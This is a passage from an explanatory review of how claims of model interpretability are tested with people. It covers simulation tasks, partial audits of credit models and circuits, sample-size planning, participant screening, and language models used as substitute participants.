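Unlike the other 2026 papers here, theirs includes an experiment with people, a pilot with 33 participants. In one task, participants saw a photo and four explanations, each for a different species, and had to pick the explanation for the true species. In the other task, they saw a single explanation and judged whether the model was right, without knowing which species it had chosen. Each figure in the table comes from 99 answers.

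| Explanation | Picked the true species | Picked the model's choice | Judged whether the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately processed parts | 43.4% | 51.5% | 53.4% |
| ProtoViT (matching image regions) | 39.4% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| Grad-CAM (a heat map) | 40.4% | 38.4% | 64.6% |
| PDiscoFormer (parts with a heat map) | 25.3% | 33.3% | 50.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The last column averages participants' accuracy on the model's correct and incorrect predictions.

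Tomczyk and colleagues call the middle column simulatability and conclude that people anticipated their model's decisions most often. But they asked participants to identify the true species, not to predict the model's choice, and warned that the model might favour a different species. A participant who saw which species the model preferred but disagreed with it would have picked another explanation and counted as a failure. The 51.5% therefore measures how often participants and the model agreed rather than forward simulation.

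The last column is closer to what an overseer needs, and participants did little better than guessing on it when they used the new model. They recognised only 41% of its wrong predictions as wrong, compared with 57% for the heat map, which is the kind of after-the-fact explanation that Rudin wanted to replace. The study had so few participants that a larger one could easily change the ranking, and Tomczyk and colleagues have one under way. For now, there is strong evidence that their model's explanations are faithful, but almost no evidence that they help people notice its mistakes.

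### Understanding part of a model

Overseers may not need to simulate a whole model. A bank examiner can check whether a model uses postcodes without predicting every loan decision. Overseers of large language models have little alternative to such partial checks. Barbiero and colleagues examined Steerling-8B, a language model with about 33,000 concepts whose meanings come from human supervision. Its predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 concepts at a time, which the researchers still consider difficult for a person to inspect. When they kept only the 16 most active concepts, the predictions got worse.

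How much an auditor can conclude from one part depends on how the model connects its parts. In an additive model without terms for pairs, an applicant's score is

score = f(income) + g(debt) + h(years in job) + …

If only the debt changes, the score changes by g(new debt) − g(old debt), whatever the other curves look like. An auditor who has read only the debt curve can therefore confirm that extra debt alone never raises anyone's score. But they can't tell who will get a loan, because that depends on the total score. They also can't conclude that indebted people tend to get lower scores, because another curve might add points for having several loans, and people with several loans usually have more debt.

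Trees allow a different kind of partial check. If the first question sends everyone who earns less than 20,000 straight to "reject", an auditor can be sure that all of those applicants are rejected without reading the rest of the tree.

Processing image parts separately has a similar benefit. Tomczyk and colleagues made 1,040 edits to 200 bird images, each replacing one part with the same part of a bird from another species. When they replaced that part's term in the original explanation and added up the terms again, they got the model's new decision every time. For the version that let parts exchange information, this worked 84% of the time. A computer did these sums, so the result shows that the displayed terms are sufficient for counterfactual simulation, but it doesn't show that people would manage it.

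Ordinary neural networks offer no such guarantee, because any part may affect any other. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to reduce this problem with weight-sparse transformers, language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. The researchers gave them simple tasks, such as ending quoted text in code with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well. The remaining part is called a circuit.

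The researchers who built the models measured interpretability by counting the connections in each circuit, and also read some circuits themselves. In the quotation-mark circuit, one unit detects a quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. A later step copies that information to the end of the text. This evidence does not include a test of whether other people could use the circuits. Barbiero and colleagues add that sparse weights restrict how a model computes, but not what its parts mean.

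An overseer could still run some useful checks on a circuit like this. They could remove the rest of the model to see whether the circuit can do the task alone, and remove the circuit to see whether the rest of the model can do the task without it, at least on the inputs tested. An overseer who understood the circuit could also look for inputs that it would handle incorrectly, such as nested quotation marks.

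If a bank examiner found a circuit that used postcodes in a credit model, they could remove it and see which decisions changed. Failing to find one would be much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use applicants' locations, because parts the examiner hasn't checked might get the same information from an applicant's branch or employer.

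## How should claims of interpretability be tested with people?

A bank examiner can learn something about a credit model by removing a circuit and seeing which decisions change. But testing whether other examiners could find and use the same circuit requires an experiment with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim divided tests of interpretability into three levels, according to who takes part and how realistic the task is.

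### Three levels of evaluation

In an application-grounded evaluation, the people who will use a model do their real work with it. The lender would give its own loan officers real applications and count how many of the model's bad decisions they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with a demanding baseline, how well people do the same work with explanations written by another person. These tests are expensive because experts have little time, but they directly measure whether loan officers can catch the model's bad decisions, which is what the lender wants to know.

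In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simpler task that keeps the essential part of the real one. Forward and counterfactual simulation are tasks of this kind. The experiments with aliens' medicines, with wines and mushrooms, and with worksheets of anonymous features are all human-grounded evaluations. Participants don't have to be experts, so researchers can recruit hundreds of them.

A functionally-grounded evaluation measures some property of the model or explanation, such as the depth of a decision tree, without human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is reasonable once experiments have shown that the property matters to people, or when a method is too new to justify a study. They complained that researchers often skipped the experiments, declared a family of models interpretable, and then competed to build the most accurate model in that family.

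A property of an explanation can improve a lot without helping anyone. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 200 people saw curves that each had a peak or a valley hidden among random wiggles. They had to predict whether a supposed AI would put each curve in Class A (peak) or Class B (valley), without being told this rule. A coloured band was meant to mark the part of the curve that determined the class. For one group the band was in exactly the right place, and for three others the researchers shifted it so that only part of it was. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

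| Share of the band in the right place | Average accuracy (guessing would score 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

People did little better than guessing in both the 55% and the 70% group, and the data rule out a difference of 10 percentage points or more between them. Yet improving a method from 55% to 70% on this measure would count as clear progress by the usual standards. The experiment was too small to tell whether going from 85% to 100% helps.

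### Predicting a model by knowing the right answer

Even real participants may score well in forward simulation without understanding the model. Suppose the lender's model decides correctly on 90% of applicants. An officer who always knows the right decision can ignore the model, give that decision as the prediction, and be right 90% of the time.

Few officers are that good, but the problem doesn't depend on perfection. Let a be the share of cases that the model gets right and h the share that the person gets right. If there are two possible answers and the person's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

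agreement = a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

| Person's own accuracy | Agreement with a model that is right on 90% of the test cases | Agreement when it is right on only 50% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% | 50% |
| 60% | 58% | 50% |

As the last column suggests, the experimenter can fix this by adding cases that the model gets wrong until they make up half of the test, so that knowing the right answers no longer helps people predict the model.

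A score on a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect model decisions doesn't measure how well people predict the model in ordinary use, so the experimenter should report the two halves separately. Suppose an officer predicts 85% of the model's correct decisions and 45% of its incorrect ones. The test score is 65%. If the model is right on 90% of ordinary applications, the officer would predict 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 45%, or 81%, of its decisions on them, but would still fail to predict 55% of the incorrect ones.

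Extra error cases only partly solve the problem, because people and models often make the same mistakes. The officer and the model may both misjudge an applicant with a high income and hidden debts, and they will then agree only because they made the same mistake. A comparison group that sees the same cases without the explanation accounts for this, since its members will make those mistakes too.

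Experimenters can also hide what the class labels mean. Bin Rawshan and colleagues interviewed students about their reasoning and called the two classes of mushroom "Type 1" and "Type 2", so that the students couldn't rely on beliefs about what makes a mushroom poisonous.

### Separating an explanation from what people already know

Hase and Bansal combined extra error cases with a before-and-after comparison. Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted whether a neural network would classify a film review as positive or negative, and others predicted whether it would classify a person as earning more than $50,000 a year.

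In the forward simulation test, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. The new cases never came with explanations, because many explanations reveal the network's output. LIME, for example, fits a small weighted sum to the network's behaviour around one case, and its display included the network's predicted output. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the network's output for an edited case, first without and then with an explanation of the original.

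Students predicted 70% of the network's outputs in the forward test before they saw any explanations. Knowing the right answers should have let them predict only 50%, so they had either learned from the examples or shared some of the network's mistakes. Without this first round, a researcher could have credited the explanations with the entire 20-point difference.

The table combines both tests and shows how much accuracy changed once students had the explanations.

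| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (weights for one case) | +1.0 points | +11.3 points |
| Anchor (a rule that holds around one case) | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype (a similar known case) | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary (edits that flip the output) | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's effect on the income data was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal regrouped the answers by type of test, prototypes also raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation, by 9.5 points. Two of 20 overlapping comparisons were therefore significant. Chance alone would produce about one, so both findings need repeating. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the experiment may have missed benefits from some of the other explanations.

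The design also doesn't rule out practice as a cause of some of the improvement, because no participants studied the examples a second time without explanations. Practice probably didn't contribute much, since accuracy barely changed with several of the explanations.

Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, which is no evidence that ratings predict usefulness. In the experiment with the curves, people's ratings tracked their accuracy only when the band was in exactly the right place. A lender that asks its staff whether they understand a model may therefore get the least reliable answers where the explanations are worst.

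### Editing a case to change the output

Another way to keep prior knowledge out of the results is to choose a task that people are bad at. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half fake, which people classify correctly only about 60% of the time. One model, a weighted sum of the words in the review, was right 88% of the time, and the other, a neural network, BERT, was right 90% of the time. Someone who knew nothing about either model would, by the formula above, agree with it about 58% of the time.

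The 173 participants, recruited online, first guessed the model's verdict on a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident in its verdict, without changing the opinion of the hotel it expressed. They saw the model's new output after each edit. Most groups also saw an explanation on the 20 practice reviews, but no group saw one on the ten test reviews.

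| Help with BERT during practice | Guessed the verdict | Reversed the verdict in the test | Fall in BERT's confidence in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients (another way of highlighting words) | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Weights from a surrogate model | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| The same weights and a list of 40 telling words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

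None of the explanations clearly improved people's guesses, which stayed close to the 58% they could have reached without knowing anything about BERT. The weighted sum was no easier to predict. People who had seen its weights during practice correctly guessed 54.5% of its verdicts, compared with 53.1% for people who had not seen them.

In the editing task, however, people who had seen the list of telling words reversed more than twice as many verdicts as people who had no help. Predicting a verdict requires judging how all the words in a review add up, but changing one or two strong words can be enough to reverse it. Forward simulation alone would not have detected this knowledge, which is what someone would need to get a fake review past the model.

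LIME and integrated gradients explain one review at a time, and neither helped in the test. The surrogate's word list describes the model's behaviour across all reviews, which is probably why people could apply it to new ones.

### A test for the lender's tree

Suppose the lender wants to claim that its officers can follow and check a decision tree with seven questions. It assigns officers at random to two groups. Both practise on 20 applications, guessing each decision and then seeing the model's, but only one group has the tree. Neither group gets feedback after that, because it would let the officers keep learning the boundary from the cases.

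| Task | What the officers do | How the lender scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | predict the model's decision on 40 new applications, half of which it gets wrong | agreement with the model, separately for its right and wrong decisions |
| Counterfactual simulation | change one feature as little as possible to reverse the decision on 20 applications | whether the decision changes, and how much larger the change was than necessary |
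| Finding a planted fault | say whether the model has a fault and which applicants it affects | correct location, with a penalty for finding faults in sound models |

The officers do all three tasks with the tree in view, then repeat them with new material and the tree hidden. The other group also does both rounds, so the lender can see how much practice or tiredness changes the scores. Suppose the tree group's accuracy in forward simulation falls from 85% to 70%, while the other group's rises from 60% to 63%. The tree's advantage would shrink from 25 points to 7. The lender could claim that officers can follow the tree when they see it, but would have little evidence that they remember it.

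For the two simulation tasks, the lender should call the decisions "Type 1" and "Type 2". In the search for faults it should use the real names, because an officer can object to a rule about debt only if they know that the rule decides who gets a loan.

The lender has to plant the faults because nobody has a complete list of those a real model already contains, so nobody could tell which ones the officers missed. It should plant several kinds, such as a bizarre exception, a debt limit that is slightly too strict, and unfair treatment of people with one combination of income and job history. Officers can spot a bizarre exception by reading the tree, so a test with only that kind of fault would make the tree look easier to audit than it is.

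About half of the models should be sound, or an officer could do well by always reporting a fault. When the tree is hidden, the officers look for a different fault in a stack of past decisions. The lender must make sure the stack includes some applicants affected by that fault, since a random sample could easily miss them.

Asking officers to write down the model's rule is also worthwhile. In the experiment with the curves, some people predicted the classes accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. An officer who did the same would pass the simulation tasks but mislead a colleague about the model's rule.

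### How many people the test needs

The lender should decide beforehand what difference would matter. Suppose it wants to detect a rise in forward simulation from 65% without the tree to 75% with it. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size, the number of independent answers per group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 326

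The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much individual answers vary. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many answers.

If each officer gives 40 answers, nine officers might seem to be enough. But 40 answers from one person aren't independent, because someone who has misread the tree will get many of them wrong. Statisticians describe this with a within-person correlation, which is 0 if one answer reveals nothing about the same person's other answers and 1 if it reveals everything. For m answers per person and a correlation of r, the required number of answers grows by a factor of

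1 + (m − 1) × r

With 40 answers and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.95. The lender then needs about 962 answers per group, or 25 people.

The true correlation may well be higher. The spread of scores in the curve experiment implies about 0.22 for the group whose band was exactly in the right place and 0.09 for the group at 85%. Some people in the first group had worked out what to look for and did very well, while others were still guessing.

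| Within-person correlation | People per group with 20 answers each | With 40 answers each | With unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 32 | 25 | 17 |
| 0.09 | 45 | 37 | 30 |
| 0.22 | 85 | 79 | 72 |

When people differ a lot, asking each of them more questions hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.22, doubling the number of answers per person reduces the number of people needed per group by only six. The lender should also report how many officers reached a useful level, since a group can average 69% even when few of its members score near 69%.

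The curve experiment had about 50 people per group, but scores varied more than its planners had assumed. This probably contributed to the uncertain result for the step from 85% to 100%.

The search for faults needs more people than the simulation tasks do. If each officer examines one model and gives one answer, detecting a rise in success from 65% to 75% takes 326 officers per group. With 25 per group, the lender could reliably detect only a large difference, such as 30% against 70%. The lender could instead give each officer several short trees to examine, but officers who find a fault in the first tree will know what to look for in the next.

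The lender needs a different calculation to claim that two conditions are equally good, for instance that officers do just as well with the tree hidden. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small experiment misses most differences. The curve experiment used a margin of 10 points, fixed in advance, and two groups were judged much the same only if the data ruled out a gap that large.

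### Who takes part

Many experiments report results only for people who passed a screening test. Lage and colleagues kept 367 of their 900 recruits in the analysis of the alien rules, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues kept 340 people and excluded 300.

Screening participants is useful because people online sometimes click through without reading, and their answers would hide a real effect. But screening can also remove people who tried and failed to understand the explanation, and the experiment should measure those failures.

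With a decision tree in view, Bin Rawshan and colleagues' participants correctly predicted 78.7% of the network's decisions about mushrooms. If 340 out of 640 people would pass the screen in any group, and those who failed would have guessed, the average for everyone would be roughly 65%. The assumption about guessing is pessimistic, because some of the excluded people could have learned to read a tree with more help.

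Screening participants can also bias a comparison. If people have to pass a test on the explanation they will use, and more fail the test on trees than the test on weights, the people left in the tree group will be more able than those left in the weights group. In the curve experiment, participants took the comprehension check before the researchers assigned them to a group, which avoids this problem.

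Arora and colleagues tested recruits on two reviews and dropped anyone who answered within five seconds, skipped the editing or wrote ungrammatical edits. Such a screen mostly removes careless people. A harder screen makes sense if the workplace also uses one. For example, if a lender requires officers to pass a test on reading decision trees before they can review decisions, it can reasonably study only the officers who passed, provided it also reports how many failed.

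Students and AI enthusiasts are easy to recruit but may differ from overseers in what they know. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether explanations helped 28 student volunteers predict a language model's answers. The volunteers were generally interested in AI research, and 18 of them rated their familiarity with such models at the top of a five-point scale. They may have predicted the model well partly because they had used similar ones for years. Loan officers know less about language models but much more about loans, so they could be worse at simulating a model but better at noticing a bad rule.

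### Language models as substitute participants

A study with people takes weeks and can cost thousands of dollars. Arora and colleagues spent about $4,000 on theirs. Some researchers therefore replace the people with a language model, called a simulator, which reads the examples and explanations and then predicts the output of the model under study.

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare explanations made of concepts, such as groups of words that a text classifier seems to respond to. Running 24,560 versions of the test with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator cost about $7. Two other simulators ranked the explanations in much the same order.

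The simulator, GPT-4o-mini, seemed to have the same weakness as the officer who knows the right answers. When the classes had their real names, such as "surgeon", explanations made no detectable difference, and Poché and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself instead of predicting the classifier's answers. When they renamed the classes "Class 0", "Class 1" and so on, the explanations clearly helped. They acknowledged that they had no proof that people would rank the explanations in the same order as GPT-4o-mini did.

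Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the work with new datasets and simulators and found problems with both versions of the test. With real class names, simulators scored above 70% on several datasets before seeing any examples or explanations. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier had got wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. Simulators that scored above 70% must therefore have matched more than 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts misled both.

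Adding explanations then changed little. For one set of professions, a sensible explanation linked dentists with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while a much less helpful one listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against being a dentist. The average score was 71.2% with either explanation. Telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most on texts with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator can't score well by classifying the texts itself.

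Neutral labels such as "Class 0" created a different loophole. Poché and colleagues added a deliberately useless explanation that only named the predicted class, such as "surgeon" for a text the classifier had put in "Class 0". This explanation beat every real one because it revealed what "Class 0" meant, so the simulator could go back to classifying the texts itself.

People could use the same loophole. In an experiment with "Type 1" and "Type 2" mushrooms, an explanation that mentioned poison would reveal what the labels mean. The lender's tree could do the same, because officers who see that it assigns people with many missed payments to "Type 2" will guess that "Type 2" means rejection. The lender could add a third group that is told what the labels mean but never sees the tree. If the group that sees the tree does no better than this third group, the tree has helped only by revealing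 what the labels mean.

These results come from simulators with at most 15 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first, and larger models may behave differently. A stronger model might be better at following the instruction to imitate the classifier. But it would also find the right answer more often, which could make it more likely to take the shortcut of giving that answer instead of the classifier's.

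Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley make the best case for simulators in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026). They adapted five published studies of explanations so that 14 language models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5, could take part, and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. They point out that two badly calibrated thermometers can still agree about which of two rooms is warmer. Similarly, a simulator will rank two explanations correctly as long as its errors on them differ by less than the true gap between them.

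Suppose people predict 75% of decisions correctly with a tree and 65% with weights. A simulator that scores 95% and 88% overestimates their accuracy by 20 and 23 points. It still ranks the tree first, because the difference between those errors is smaller than the 10-point gap between people's scores. A simulator that scores 96% and 98% overestimates by 21 and 33 points, which is enough to rank the weights first. Both simulators put the error rate for the tree at 5% or less, so neither would show the lender that its officers will mispredict a quarter of the tree's decisions.

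The correlation between the models' rankings and people's averaged 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Three of the five studies ranked only three conditions, which makes a high correlation easy to reach by chance. Three of the six possible orders have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the right one, so a simulator that ordered the conditions at random would reach 0.5 half the time. The evidence is stronger for a study of film recommendations with six types of explanation, where the average correlation was 0.76. Kenny and colleagues also encountered the shortcut, and left one text classification task out of their main results because the language models did so well on it without help that explanations could add little.

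Simulated participants may be least like people in the ways that matter most for oversight. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), which describes a tool for rehearsing experiments on language models before people take part, cites earlier work in which simulated participants were unrealistically accurate. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found that GPT-4o couldn't accurately stand in for 30 people. Hospital staff gave vital signs the wrong number of points and students forgot the lower branches of a decision tree, but a language model with the chart or the tree in its prompt is unlikely to make either mistake. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a cognitive model that does include forgetting and slow arithmetic, but they recommend it only for improving designs before a study with people.

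A simulator is still useful as a cheap first screen. If the lender has 20 ways of laying out its tree, it could test them all on several language models, along with a version that has no tree and one that only reveals what the labels mean. This would expose unclear instructions and leaked answers for a few dollars. It could also suggest which layouts to try on officers first, though it might miss a layout that helps people mainly because it is easy to remember. The lender should therefore include one or two low-ranked layouts in the study with officers, to check whether the simulators' ranking holds for people.
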